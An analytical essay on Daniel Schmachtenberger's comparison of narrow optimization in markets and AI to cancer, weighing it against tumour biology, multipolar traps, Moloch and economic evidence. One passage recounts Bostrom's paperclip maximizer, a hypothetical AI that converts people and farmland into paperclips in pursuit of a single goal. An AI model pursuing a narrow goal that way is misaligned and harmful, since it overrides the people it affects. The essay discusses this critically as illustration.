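# Daniel Schmachtenberger's Cancer Metaphor for Narrow Optimization in Markets and AI

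## Who Schmachtenberger is and the ideas behind the metaphor

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, compares human systems that maximize one narrow measure to cancer cells. Cancer cells feed and multiply faster than the cells around them, so they appear successful at first, but they die when the body dies.

Schmachtenberger made the comparison in October 2022, in the fourth part of a series called *Bend Not Break* on The Great Simplification (2022), Nate Hagens's podcast about energy, the economy and the environment. The passage lasts about a minute. He and Hagens had already spent hours discussing the ideas behind it, and a listener who starts there meets several of their private terms at once.

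### Schmachtenberger's work

Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, an organization that tries to improve public debate about technology and global catastrophic risks. Hagens, in *The Great Simplification #20*, writes that Schmachtenberger is known mostly for the project's work on social media and AI, and calls him a co-founder of Game B, a loose idea of a society that has escaped the present one's dead end. In an earlier interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, the host introduced him as an independent thinker and a co-founder of the Neurohacker Collective, a supplement company. A short biography, organism.earth's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, also lists the collapse of civilizations and collective action problems among his interests.

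Schmachtenberger presents most of his thinking to the public in speech. He and Hagens had recorded five parts of *Bend Not Break* by May 2023, when they talked about AI for three and a half hours in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023). Other long interviews include *Daniel Schmachtenberger* on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The papers he mentions in these conversations tend to come from a team, so they do not show exactly what he would say on his own.

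Anyone who wants to establish exactly what he claims therefore has to work from transcripts, which are rough. Software produced some of them, and Rutt's producers ask readers to check with them before quoting their transcripts. The cancer passage itself ends in a garbled phrase.

Schmachtenberger also sometimes presents the same claim as fact in one conversation and as hypothetical in another. In part two of *Bend Not Break*, on The Great Simplification (2022), he said as a matter of history that animism died out almost everywhere the ox-drawn plow went, because nobody can beat an ox all day and still revere its spirit. A year later he told Hagens nearly the same story as a thought experiment, and said that "it didn't happen exactly this way anywhere". The story still illustrates his point that people who refuse a powerful tool lose to people who adopt it, but it no longer serves as historical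 evidence. He is loose with figures too, and says the plow yielded ten or perhaps a hundred times as many calories as hunting. The ideas he repeats across conversations are a better guide to his views than the phrasing or numbers in any one of them.

In a June episode of The Great Simplification (2024), he and Hagens discussed a paper by his team that replaced his earlier contrast between naive and real progress with one between "immature" and "authentic" progress. In a July episode (2024), he argued that a technology that might do irreversible, catastrophic harm should have to be proven safe. His example was leaded gasoline, which the law restricted only after the lead had spread everywhere.

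### The metacrisis

Schmachtenberger uses *metacrisis* to mean the growing set of linked global catastrophic risks and the shared causes he sees beneath them. The term overlaps with *polycrisis*, which means crises that strike together and make each other worse, and Hagens uses the two almost interchangeably. *Metacrisis* adds the claim that the crises have shared causes. NonZeroSumJames's blog post *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, which presents Schmachtenberger as the idea's key proponent, defines the metacrisis as one massive coordination problem that feeds many separate threats.

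In part two of the series on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger explained why he looks for causes that catastrophic risks share. He argued that new technology keeps adding ways to do damage, by accident or in war, so the list of possible catastrophes grows every year, as do the links between them. A campaign against soil depletion or one particular arms race can therefore succeed and leave the total danger about the same. He compared this to saving an ageing patient from heart disease, which may add a year of life at most because cancer, Alzheimer's or diabetes is likely to follow soon. Only work on ageing itself would hold off all of them.

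He calls the shared causes "generator functions". On The Jim Rutt Show he named rivalry as the first, meaning any contest in which a person, company or country can get ahead by harming outsiders or something everyone depends on. Nature is full of rivalry, but he argued that predators and prey improve slowly and together. If lions suddenly became a thousand times faster, they would eat every gazelle and then go extinct. Human tools do improve at something like that speed, so he expects rivalry combined with ever more powerful technology to end in self-destruction. In the same interview he warned against modelling human systems on evolutionary biology, because people design their tools on purpose and rivals copy them quickly. That warning seems to be in tension with his later use of tumours as a metaphor, since tumours grow by mutation and selection.

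Rutt suggested a less drastic programme, in which governments could break money's hold on politics and make companies pay for the damage they do, without rebuilding civilization. Schmachtenberger replied that this could not work even in principle. That is a very strong claim, and some of his own later examples weaken it. In the fourth part of the series on The Great Simplification, he granted that campaigners had defeated entrenched commercial interests over cigarettes and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. He said these cases differed in kind from climate change because tobacco was a single product and few industries depended on aerosol propellants, whereas every industry needs energy, as does every state that wants to keep its place in the world. This is a good reason to expect climate change to be harder to address than smoking. It is a much weaker reason to think that no catastrophic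 risk can be solved separately, since the whole economy does not depend on, for example, laboratory work on dangerous viruses.

### Moloch and the multipolar trap

Moloch, in the Hebrew Bible, is a god to whom people sacrifice children. Allen Ginsberg used the name in the second part of his poem "Howl" (1956) for an industrial civilization that destroys its young. In 2014 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander based an essay, "Meditations on Moloch", on that passage. He argues that no one is responsible for the destruction Ginsberg describes, and that Moloch is competition itself. When people compete for something and can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value, those who make the sacrifice prosper and displace those who refuse. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off. One of Alexander's examples is cancer, in which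 cells that spend their resources on copying themselves outgrow the cooperative ones until the body dies. The image was therefore already circulating among people worried about these traps eight years before Schmachtenberger used it with Hagens.

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now makes videos about game theory, has brought the figure of Moloch to a wider audience. The page for *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, her 2023 conversation with Schmachtenberger, describes Moloch as "the God of unhealthy competition". Her everyday example is the beauty filter. One user of a photo app smooths her skin and enlarges her eyes, and her pictures draw more attention than her friends' unedited ones. Her friends then start using filters to keep up. Once they all use them, nobody stands out more than before, and each now compares her real face with edited ones. Anyone who stops using filters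 on her own looks worse next to the rest.

Schmachtenberger usually uses a drier term, *multipolar trap*, for a situation in which each competitor must do what wins in the short term, although all lose if everyone does it. In game theory, this is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player gains by grabbing, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all held back. Unlike the one-round textbook game, Schmachtenberger's account includes how the winners use their winnings. In part two of the series on The Great Simplification, he described hunters who spare pregnant buffalo so that the herd will last. Then newcomers arrive who kill every buffalo they can. Sparing an animal no longer saves it, because the newcomers will shoot it anyway. They will also feed more children with it, and later use their greater numbers and better weapons against the people who held back. So the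 careful hunters start killing as many buffalo as they can too.

He finds the same structure in arms races, where no state will give up its last nuclear weapon for fear that a rival has hidden one. He also finds it in markets, where a company that stops to study how a new gene-editing tool might be misused loses its lead to one that makes a show of assessing the risks and releases its product.

Schmachtenberger argues that escaping a trap requires an agreement, a way to see who breaks it and the power to stop them. States manage this at home, where a logger who cuts down trees in a national park goes to jail, but nothing comparable binds states to one another. Hagens objected that countries fail at home too, and pointed to Germany burning more coal in 2022 and Brazil clearing rainforest for soybeans. Schmachtenberger answered that such cases are global after all, because a country whose economy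 lags loses ground to its rivals. He has a point, but if every domestic failure counts indirectly as a global trap, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. The ozone layer is a difficult case for him, because governments phased out the chemicals damaging it under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 with no world state to force them. The treaty does support his view that global governance need not mean a world government. It also suggests that some global traps are easier to escape than he tends to imply, at least where industry can find a substitute.

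### The superorganism

Hagens came to the same subject through the study of energy. He calls the world economy a *superorganism*, a term biologists use for an ant or termite colony that behaves like a single animal, because he sees it as one energy-consuming whole that no one steers. Families, companies and states each try to increase their surplus, which they count in money, and the things money buys take energy and materials to make. Their decisions are sensible locally, but together they produce a system that keeps growing whether or not anyone wants it to. He says explicitly that the superorganism is a pattern of behaviour among some eight billion people and has no body of its own.

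The argument depends heavily on the link between money and energy. Hagens puts the correlation of world economic output with energy use at about 99 percent, and with material use at about 100 percent. He acknowledges that some rich countries, including the United States, now produce more output for each unit of energy. But he says part of that gain is an accounting effect, because Americans import goods that other countries used energy to make. By his figures, those imports add the equivalent of 17 barrels of oil per person a year to the 57 that Americans burn directly. His claim therefore describes the world as a whole up to now, and a close historical correlation does not by itself show that output can never grow without energy use growing too.

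Hagens lists Moloch and *egregore* (an occultist's word for a group mind) as other names for the superorganism dynamic. The ideas are closely related, but each name emphasizes something different. Moloch is about incentives and applies equally well to beauty filters, which use hardly any fuel. The superorganism has a metabolism, and the danger comes from what it consumes. Schmachtenberger connects the two by treating the multipolar trap as a property of the superorganism that makes decent people inside it feel they cannot act decently without losing out. He is also less sure than Hagens that nobody steers the system. In part two he gave a large role to what he calls hyper-agents, the few people who are exceptionally good at using power to gain more power. When Hagens asked whether they drive the system or the system drives them, he said causation runs both ways.

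### Cancer as an older metaphor

When he uses the cancer image, Schmachtenberger acknowledges that "lots of people have drawn the analogy" between a cancer and the human presence on the biosphere. People have done so for at least seventy years, and they disagree about what the tumour represents.

In 1955 Alan Gregg, a physician at the Rockefeller Foundation, compared human population growth to a tumour, with the living world as the patient. The American novelist and essayist Edward Abbey wrote in *The Journey Home* (1977) that growth for the sake of growth is the ideology of the cancer cell. In the Canadian philosopher John McMurtry's book *The Cancer Stage of Capitalism* (1999), the tumour is money that multiplies without producing anything people need to live, and the body is society, whose defences fail to recognize the tumour. Joe Brewer, in an essay on Films For Action, starts from his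 mother's death from breast cancer and likens global capitalism to the rogue cells that killed her. He proposes that economies copy homeostasis, the body's way of keeping temperature, acidity and other conditions within safe limits.

Tom Murphy, an emeritus professor of physics at the University of California, San Diego, has worked out the parallel in more detail than most. Resilience's *MM #14* (2024), which also appears on his blog Do the Math, compares metastatic cancer with modernity, meaning roughly the ten thousand years since farming began. Humanity is the organ where the disease started, and the rest of the body is the whole community of life. Murphy doesn't think humanity deserves hatred for this, any more than a pancreas does for getting cancer. He acknowledges two differences. Cancer brings its host no benefits, while modernity brings many, which is a large part of why people keep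 it. The patient's organs also die with the tumour, but Murphy thinks humans will probably outlive modernity.

The remedy depends on what the metaphor treats as the cancer. If the cancer is people, as in Gregg's version, the remedy is fewer people, an implication that puts many readers off the metaphor altogether. If it is a set of rules or habits, people can in principle abandon them and survive. Schmachtenberger's sentence about "human presence" suggests the first reading, but the argument around it, about competitors who cannot stop without losing out, fits the second.

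Deisboeck's *Cancer* (2008), a short paper in *Medical Hypotheses*, reverses the comparison by describing solid tumours as profit-driven systems. In this account, tumours expand the surface through which they take up nutrients, which raises their energy "revenue" at a comparatively low metabolic cost. If so, a drug that only slows cell division may leave the surviving cells with a larger surplus and help the tumour grow back.

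## What the metaphor says and how well it fits the biology of cancer

### The passage and its relatives

The cancer passage comes about 18 minutes into episode 42 of The Great Simplification, which Hagens (2022) announced in *Bend Not Break* on 26 October 2022. Just before the passage, Schmachtenberger argued that winning a contest doesn't prove merit. He gave the examples of China taking Tibet and colonists taking Native American land, and attributed both to violence and productive capacity. He added that winning doesn't prove the winner will last either, citing multipolar traps.

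Schmachtenberger uses cancer to illustrate narrow optimization. In the transcript on The Great Simplification, he says that cancer cells seem to be winning because they use resources and reproduce faster than other cells, but that their number typically peaks right before they and the patient die. In his comparison, humanity likewise extracts as much as it can from the living world and so breaks what it depends on.

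ServiceSpace's *Multi-polar Traps* reproduces an edited version of the passage without its source, under the heading "The Cancer Cell's Victory". This version fixes the garbled ending and softens a swear word a few lines later, so the podcast's own transcript is better to quote.

In other conversations he makes much the same point with other images. In Future Thinkers' *Phase Shifting Humanity*, an interview from around the start of 2017, he compared humanity to a baby late in pregnancy. Anyone who did not know about birth, he said, would take the baby for a serious parasite and expect the mother to die. But the baby feeds on her body only for a limited time, and then begins a different way of life. The writer Charles Eisenstein similarly likens humanity to a tumour in every respect, then suggests that what looks like a disease may be a metamorphosis. We cannot tell from the growth alone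 which image is right, since a foetus and a tumour both grow quickly on someone else's blood supply. The 2022 passage does not mention birth, though that may reflect the point he was making that day more than a change of mind. In the 2023 conversation about AI, Schmachtenberger and Hagens still spoke of a host but no longer of a tumour. Schmachtenberger said the superorganism is on a path that "does kill its host and thus itself".

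### Cheater cells

Biologists who study cancer as an evolutionary process describe it in terms close to Schmachtenberger's. A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, according to Ask Biologist's *Are Your Cells Cooperating or Cheating?*, an Arizona State University podcast, and they have to cooperate for the body to work. In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* (2021), the podcast's guest, Athena Aktipis, a psychologist who studies cooperation, describes *cheater cells*, which take the benefits of a multicellular body while breaking the cooperation that sustains it. They divide when they should not, survive when they should die, take supplies from other cells, fail to do their own jobs and pollute the space around them.

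The word "cheater" implies no intention. Cells sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA to divide. Most errors are useless or harmful to the cell, but occasionally one lets a cell ignore a signal to stop dividing. That cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and they inherit the error. Further errors accumulate among these descendants, and the variants that multiply best under local conditions become the most common. A tumour is therefore a product of natural selection among the cells of one body over months or decades. This is the strongest part of Schmachtenberger's comparison, because selection favours whatever reproduces now, even if that later kills the body.

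Aktipis writes that cheating is "not merely a metaphor for cancer" but describes what the cells actually do. The fit is close partly because biologists had already described tumours in social terms before Schmachtenberger made his comparison. Aktipis began with computer models of cooperation, hoping to learn what keeps human societies stable, and only later noticed that cancer cells behaved like the cheaters in her models. The shared vocabulary shows that the same models can describe both cases, but it is not independent evidence that societies will share a tumour's fate.

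Contrary to his description, cancer cells do not always reproduce faster than healthy ones. Cells in the gut lining and bone marrow divide faster than those of many tumours, which is why chemotherapy that attacks dividing cells also causes nausea and anaemia. Healthy tissue keeps its size because cells die or leave about as fast as new ones appear, while in a tumour that balance fails. The better parallel for a human system would be growth that no signal can stop, whatever its speed. If anything, this helps his argument, because a slow-growing industry can be as hard to halt as a fast-growing one.

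The claim about peak numbers is roughly right for an untreated cancer that kills by growing and spreading. Such a tumour usually grows more slowly as it gets larger, but it still grows, so the cell count is highest near the end. The claim is less reliable as a general rule. Treatment may shrink a tumour before the patient dies of an infection or a blood clot, and a small tumour in the brain can kill sooner than a much larger one elsewhere. Many old men die with prostate cancer that had nothing to do with their deaths. Bodies do not fail at any particular number of cancer cells. The argument needs only the weaker claim that a population's size is a poor guide to its security, because a population can reach a new high every month and still be close to collapse.

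Tumours also differ from a simple race because their cells can cooperate. They can supply each other with growth factors and help hide each other from the immune system. In one study that Aktipis cites, clusters of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times as likely as single cells to start a new tumour. Cells that cheat the body can still help one another, much as companies in a cartel can cooperate at their customers' expense.

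Competition among cancer cells can even help the patient when it is managed from outside. In adaptive therapy, doctors give only enough of a drug to keep a tumour small. The surviving drug-sensitive cells compete with resistant cells for resources, which keeps the resistant population low. Aktipis reports that in early trials on aggressive prostate cancer, the method controlled tumours for at least 34 months, against an average of about 13 with standard treatment.

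### Many bodies, one biosphere

If cheater cells outbreed cooperative ones, it is puzzling that animals live as long as they do. The forum post *Superintelligence is cancer* raises the same puzzle, noting that people are not walking tumours even though cancer cells can outgrow normal ones.

Selection works on whole bodies as well as on cells. Animals that die young of cancer leave few offspring, so heritable traits that restrain cell division tend to spread. Over hundreds of millions of years, this process built several layers of defence. As Aktipis explains in Scientific American, a cell can normally divide only when its neighbours trigger the release of growth signals. The immune system attacks many cells that behave abnormally. A gene called TP53 makes a protein that responds to signs of damage by halting division and starting repairs. If the repairs are not enough, the protein triggers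 programmed cell death, in which the cell destroys itself.

Large animals show how effective such defences can be. They have more cells that could turn cancerous, yet larger species do not get more cancer than smaller ones, a puzzle biologists call Peto's paradox. Elephants have 40 copies of their version of TP53 where humans have two, and Aktipis and others think this is part of the explanation. People born with only one working copy have a very high risk of cancer. Even good defences have limits, because selection favours them mainly while an animal can still reproduce or help its young, and most human cancers appear after that.

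Cells in a body also have a reason to cooperate that companies and countries lack. Apart from copying errors, they share one genome. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes, so a liver cell that limits its own growth helps those genes spread. A logging firm has no comparable stake in a rival's success.

The largest mismatch is that there is only one biosphere. Bodies acquired their defences because there were many bodies, and the badly defended ones died while others survived. There is no population of Earths in which those with reckless inhabitants die out and those with restrained inhabitants reproduce. Schmachtenberger noticed this problem himself in 2017, when he told Future Thinkers that some parasites become milder over time because strains that quickly kill their hosts have little chance to spread, but that humans cannot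 learn this way by killing lots of planets. (Parasites do not always become milder. Malaria, for example, can spread from a bedridden patient because mosquitoes carry it.) Tom Murphy, the physicist who compares modernity with metastatic cancer, draws a related contrast on Do the Math (2024). He argues that organs and species have survived together for millions of years, which shows that their arrangement works, while a cancer has passed no such test. Defences for the biosphere would therefore have to come from foresight or from lessons people draw from smaller disasters.

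Smaller disasters are possible because there are many human societies but only one biosphere. When Schmachtenberger and Hagens discussed selection among groups in the 2023 conversation, Hagens cited the biologists E. O. Wilson and David Sloan Wilson for the idea that selfish individuals beat cooperative ones within a group, while cooperative groups beat selfish groups. Cancer fits this pattern, since cheater cells outcompete other cells within a body, and bodies that restrain them outcompete other bodies. If human societies followed it too, one might expect the wasteful ones to lose.

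In one of Schmachtenberger's own examples, a tribe that cuts down its forest gets timber and food, which it can use to conquer a tribe that left its trees standing. A tumour gives a body no such advantage over its neighbours. Competition between bodies therefore restrains cheating cells, whereas in his account of human history, competition between groups often rewards the cheaters, at least until the forest is gone. This makes the human case look worse than the biological one. It also makes cancer a poor model for the part of his theory about war and economic rivalry, where whole societies compete.

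The claim that cancer cells die with their host also has exceptions. In a few transmissible cancers, living tumour cells pass from one animal to another. Dogs spread one during mating, and its cells descend from a dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread facial tumours by biting, and some clams and mussels catch a cancer resembling leukaemia from cells that drift through seawater. Each of these lineages has outlived many hosts. Such cancers are rare, and tumours generally die with their host because their cells have no way to reach another.

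Schmachtenberger says that societies ruined their land for thousands of years, but only locally, and that groups short of resources moved until no unoccupied land was left. Similarly, in a model of tumours that Aktipis and her colleagues published in 2012, cells that used resources faster evolved a greater tendency to move, which may be one reason cancers spread. A people that exhausts one valley and settles the next resembles a transmissible cancer more than an ordinary one, so his comparison with an ordinary tumour fits only where the damage is global.

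### Whether one cell can stop

After the cancer passage, Hagens asked, half-jokingly, whether the purpose of their conversation was "to educate and influence cancer cells to become self-aware" and change their behaviour. His question raises the main difference between people and cells. Cells respond to chemical signals, but unlike people, they cannot foresee the death of the body or negotiate over how to prevent it.

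Schmachtenberger answered on The Great Simplification that awareness alone would not be enough. He imagined a cell reasoning, "If I stop being a cancer cell, the body's still going to die". The other cells would carry on, so the cell that stopped would give up its gains and still die. He then described rival tribes in a forest, who face the same problem as his buffalo hunters. A tribe that spares the trees loses them to its rival anyway and is weaker in the next war, so both tribes race to cut them down.

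The cancer metaphor usually has a different moral. Peter Russell, in *Waking Up in Time*, calls cancers somewhat stupid for killing their hosts, and compares humanity's behaviour with insanity. In Schmachtenberger's version, each cell could be sane. The fault lies in their situation, a multipolar trap, which better information would not remove. But the argument assumes that one participant's restraint doesn't affect whether the body survives, which is nearly always true of a single cell in a large tumour but not always true of a company or a country.

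An invented example shows why this matters. Ten firms share a forest for 20 years, and each decides at the start whether to cut with restraint or to over-cut. Restraint earns a firm 2 a year and over-cutting earns 3. The forest can stand up to three over-cutters indefinitely. If four or more over-cut, it fails after year 5 and nobody earns anything more. What a firm should do depends on how many of the other nine over-cut:

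| Other firms that over-cut | Earnings from restraint | Earnings from over-cutting |
|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | 40 | 60 |
| Exactly three | 40 | 15 |
| Four to nine | 10 | 15 |

If all nine other firms over-cut, the forest will fail whatever the tenth does. Restraint then earns the tenth firm 2 a year for five years, a total of 10, while over-cutting earns it 15. It therefore over-cuts, and the others do the same for the same reason. The trap Schmachtenberger describes is this stable outcome, in which no firm can do better by changing course alone.

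Now suppose that exactly three others over-cut. If the firm holds back, it earns 40 and the forest lasts. If it joins them as the fourth over-cutter, the forest fails and the firm earns 15. All seven restrained firms face this choice, so they hold back. Each of the three over-cutters earns 60 and would earn only 40 if it stopped, so they carry on. This outcome is also stable and preserves the forest, but it is unfair, and the firms may quarrel over which three get the larger share.

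The same firms can therefore reach either outcome, depending on what they expect of each other. Seven firms have to change together to move from universal over-cutting to the better outcome. If only six change, four over-cutters remain, the forest still fails and the six earn 10 each. If seven change, each of them earns 40 instead of 15, and none gains by returning to over-cutting. Schmachtenberger allows for something like this when he says that a cell's restraint is pointless unless it can stop "a certain critical mass" of the others. His conclusion that everyone must race to cut the trees is too strong whenever a critical mass is achievable.

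The example assumes conditions that favor restraint. Each firm knows exactly where the limit is. Firms cutting a real forest would not, so one might wrongly believe that there is room for one more over-cutter. The firms in the example are also patient. If a firm valued each year's income a fifth less than the previous year's, the long stream of earnings from restraint would be worth about 9.9 to it at the start, and the quick profit from joining three over-cutters about 10.1. It would then over-cut even if it knew that doing so would destroy the forest.

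The example also leaves out war. The restrained firms accept 40 while three rivals earn 60, which is sensible if they care only about their own income. If the richer firms could use the extra 20 to drive out the others, 40 might not be enough to survive on, and a restrained firm might prefer to ruin the forest and keep level with its rivals. Schmachtenberger's tribes are in that position, and he thinks great powers are too. How well his argument applies to a real case depends largely on whether the competitors can survive being somewhat behind.

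## Markets as a system that maximizes one measure

A company in a competitive market is in much the same position as a tribe in Schmachtenberger's forest, because if it falls far enough behind, it loses its investors and closes. In March 2023 he extended the argument from individual competitors to the world economy, telling Liv Boeree that the economy already behaves like a misaligned superintelligence. A *superintelligence* is a system far better than any person at achieving goals, and it is *misaligned* if its goals do not match what the people it affects want or need.

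### Capital as paperclips

The argument borrows from the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. A powerful AI's only goal is to make paperclips. It eventually turns everything into paperclips, including people and their farmland, because they contain atoms it can use, not because it is hostile to people. In the version that Schmachtenberger and Boeree discuss, the economy takes the AI's place and turns forests, labour and ideas into capital, even when this harms the people who do the work. The economy's planning happens in human minds rather than on computer chips.

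Boeree released the conversation, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism*, on 30 March 2023, five months after the cancer passage, as the first episode of her podcast, Win-Win with Liv Boeree. Its chapter list includes Moloch, capitalism and misalignment, but not cancer. The tumour and the paperclip maximizer illustrate a similar point, since both do very well by one measure while destroying things that the measure leaves out.

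In May 2023 he explained to Hagens how human minds could be the working parts of such a system. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The prospect of profit leads some people to search for new ways to make money and others to exploit what they find, and he compared this to the search and optimization that computers perform. He concluded, according to the transcript, that companies, states and the world as a whole already form a superintelligence "running on all the humans as general intelligences". But a few minutes later he said they had not finished answering whether the market is a superintelligence, so he may hold the claim less firmly than it sounds.

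In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl praises companies, governments and religions as superintelligent because they let large communities achieve things that individuals could not. His example is the Japanese practice of *kaizen*, in which factory workers learn enough about the whole production process to improve their own step. Since calling an institution superintelligent does not show that it does harm, Schmachtenberger needs a separate argument that the economy's goals are bad.

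The essayist Gwern doubts that companies are even intelligent. In a comment reproduced on the page for Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, a later podcast interview, he calls corporations "extremely stupid, much stupider than the sum of their parts". Gwern adds that companies cannot copy themselves reliably, so natural selection acts on them only weakly, and no single well-run company takes over the business world the way fitter strains of the COVID virus displaced the others. This is a problem for the cancer metaphor too, because a successful cancer cell passes its advantage to its descendants, while a successful company often fails to reproduce its success in a second office. Gwern's argument is less of a problem for the claim about the economy as a whole, since a market can combine what millions of people know even if each company is unintelligent.

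The paperclips are a weaker part of the comparison. Paperclips serve only the AI's goal, whereas people want capital because they can exchange it for food, medicine or a house. Schmachtenberger partly acknowledges this when he describes money as "optionality", a means to whatever goals its owner has. A market therefore does respond to human wants, but only to those of people who can pay. People not yet born and whales have no money. This misalignment is real, but milder than the one in the thought experiment.

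### Prices, profit and liability

In Civilization Emerging's *When the System Is the Source of the Problems*, Schmachtenberger calls the economy a "maladaptive collective intelligence" and uses a tree to show how it loses information. A living tree feeds pollinators, houses birds, holds soil in place and prevents floods downstream, but no one's accounts record these benefits. When someone cuts it into planks, it is worth 1,000 dollars to one owner. The lost benefits are an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people or things outside the decision that caused it.

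Schmachtenberger told Hagens that companies pay for raw materials roughly what it costs to extract them, plus a small margin. A company that also paid to recycle the material and prevent the pollution would have to charge far more than its rivals and would lose its customers. He concluded that no company can pay the full cost unless every company has to.

Some of his claims about prices are too strong. He writes that coal power would cost "orders of magnitude more" if its price included the damage it does. In 2011 Paul Epstein, a physician at Harvard, and colleagues estimated that including this damage would double or triple the price of coal power in the United States, which is less than one order of magnitude. He also writes that simplified measures of value are the source of all externalities. Boeree's example of fish farmers on a shared lake suggests otherwise. Each farmer saves money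 by switching off an expensive filter, and the pollution reduces everyone's catch. Even if they all knew exactly how much damage they were doing, they could still switch the filters off, because each keeps the whole saving and bears only part of the damage. Better measurement would help only if someone also made them pay for the damage.

Governments sometimes charge companies for the damage they cause. Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and many factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Their emissions have fallen by about half, though subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed. In 2026 the EU began to extend the charge to some imports, so that foreign producers who pay nothing for their emissions cannot use that advantage to undercut European ones. Without a world government, these 27 countries have met Schmachtenberger's condition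 that everyone has to pay, but only for some products and one kind of damage.

Schmachtenberger also blames the legal duty of a company's directors to maximize profit. He acknowledges that the duty exists because shareholders, including pension funds, need some assurance that managers will not waste their money. But the duty is less strict than he suggests. American courts rarely second-guess a director's honest business judgment, and in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) the Supreme Court said that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. Investors probably put more pressure on directors than the law does, since they can sell their shares or replace the board.

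His argument about limited liability is stronger. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not have to pay its remaining debts. A company with 100 million dollars in assets might consider a project with a 99 percent chance of earning 10 million and a 1 percent chance of causing 5 billion in damage. On average, the project earns 9.9 million and causes 50 million in damage, so society loses about 40 million. But the shareholders can lose only the company's 100 million, an average loss of 1 million, so they come out almost 9 million ahead, and even decent people could consider the project a good investment.

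Schmachtenberger goes too far when he says that the company pays a fine while the people who made the decision go unpunished. Limited liability protects shareholders, but managers can still go to prison for their own crimes. In 2017 an American judge sentenced a Volkswagen manager to seven years for his part in cheating on diesel emissions tests. Such sentences are rare, though, and managers can't be imprisoned for harm that is legal.

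He adds that markets reward whoever worries least about risk. A company that skips the safety analysis releases its product first, attracts users and investors, and can spend some of the money on lobbying against regulation. A competitor that does the analysis and finds no safe way to proceed has nothing to sell, so it has no money to influence anyone. The argument is strongest for products that become more useful as more people use them, because latecomers struggle to catch up. Even there, the first company does not always win. Facebook, for example, was not the first social network. The argument is weak for medicines, because American law requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so a company cannot get to market sooner by skipping the trials.

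Companies also answer to customers, courts and their own staff, so saying they have one goal is a simplification. Boeree told Hear This Idea that a corporation is set up to maximize shareholder profit and has a conscience only if the people in it do, which she said is usually the case. She does not object to profit that rises and falls with the health of customers and the living world, but she thinks it usually does so only in part. This claim is easier to defend than the paperclip version, and it suggests that misalignment is a matter of degree and varies by industry.

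### The hunger agency

Schmachtenberger's best example of a narrow goal comes from outside business. He asks Hagens to imagine an organization, perhaps part of the United Nations, whose task is to reduce world hunger. Its superiors judge it by the number of people it feeds, and its budget and its leaders' jobs depend on that number. It can raise the number with farming methods that wear out topsoil, with fertilizer that runs into the sea and creates zones without oxygen, and with pesticides that kill pollinators. A director who refused to use these methods would report fewer people fed and might lose the job to someone willing to use them.

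Although nobody in the example is greedy and the goal is admirable, dividing up the work causes harm. No one can attend to the whole world at once, so governments create specialized bodies and judge each by results it can count. That leaves soil and fisheries to some other body, or to no one.

The example also suggests a partial remedy that he does not discuss there. Ruined soil will eventually feed fewer people, so an agency judged on its results over 30 years would have a reason to protect it. The longer period would do less for fishermen hundreds of miles away, because the agency would still not count their losses. Judging results over a longer period is a separate reform from counting the effects on more people, and it is often easier because the agency can keep its existing goal.

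The agency makes no profit, so profit alone cannot be the problem. Schmachtenberger accepts this. He told Hagens that communist and feudal systems also pursued narrow goals and damaged the environment, and Civilization Emerging describes socialism and communism as versions of the same underlying system, of which capitalism is the most effective. Soviet whaling supports his view. He complains that in a market a living whale is worth nothing until someone turns it into meat, but Soviet crews killed whales to meet targets in a state plan, even though the country had little use for much of the catch. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, they killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they reported.

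If planned economies do the same kind of damage, then capitalism is one example of the problem and not its cause, and replacing it would not be enough. Schmachtenberger says this himself, and wants a system that does not yet exist. But blaming every large society in history makes it harder to explain why some of them did much less damage than others, which is what a reformer most needs to understand.

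### Growth as a by-product

Hagens had long thought that the economy's compulsion to grow was the root of the trouble. When he put this to Schmachtenberger, Schmachtenberger replied that "narrow goal-achieving is the underlying generative dynamic" and that growth is a second-order effect. A company or country pursuing a goal benefits from having a surplus, which it can spend on whatever it turns out to need. Its greater security makes its rivals less secure, so they build up surpluses too, and then it needs a bigger one. The world economy grows as a result, even though none of them is trying to make it grow.

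The cancer metaphor fits awkwardly with Schmachtenberger's view that economic growth is a by-product of pursuing a goal. Cancer cells multiply without restraint, but the tumour they form has no goal. If he is right, an economy could stop growing and still be dangerous. Two countries with stagnant economies can run an arms race by spending less on everything else, and Boeree's beauty filters do harm without using much energy or material. The paperclip maximizer fits his view better than a tumour does, because it starts with a goal and expands only to serve it.

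Hagens also attributes growth to the financial system. He says the economy has to keep growing because banks create the money they lend but not the money borrowers need to pay the interest. Economists dispute this. Banks spend much of the interest they receive on wages, dividends and other costs, and borrowers can then earn that money again. In 2015 the ecological economists Tim Jackson and Peter Victor built a model of an economy with interest-bearing debt and found that it could remain stable without growing. Both are sympathetic to limits on growth, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

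### Cigarettes, refrigerants and energy

In the dialogue that ServiceSpace reproduces, Schmachtenberger grants that campaigners have beaten profitable industries before, over cigarettes and over CFCs, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. But he says climate change is different because every industry needs energy.

He describes CFCs mainly as propellants for aerosol cans, which makes them sound easy to give up. Boeree, who cites the same case as a successful escape from a trap, points out that they were also integral to refrigeration. Much of the world's food supply depends on refrigerators. Manufacturers found other chemicals that did the same job, so governments did not have to persuade anyone to live without refrigerators.

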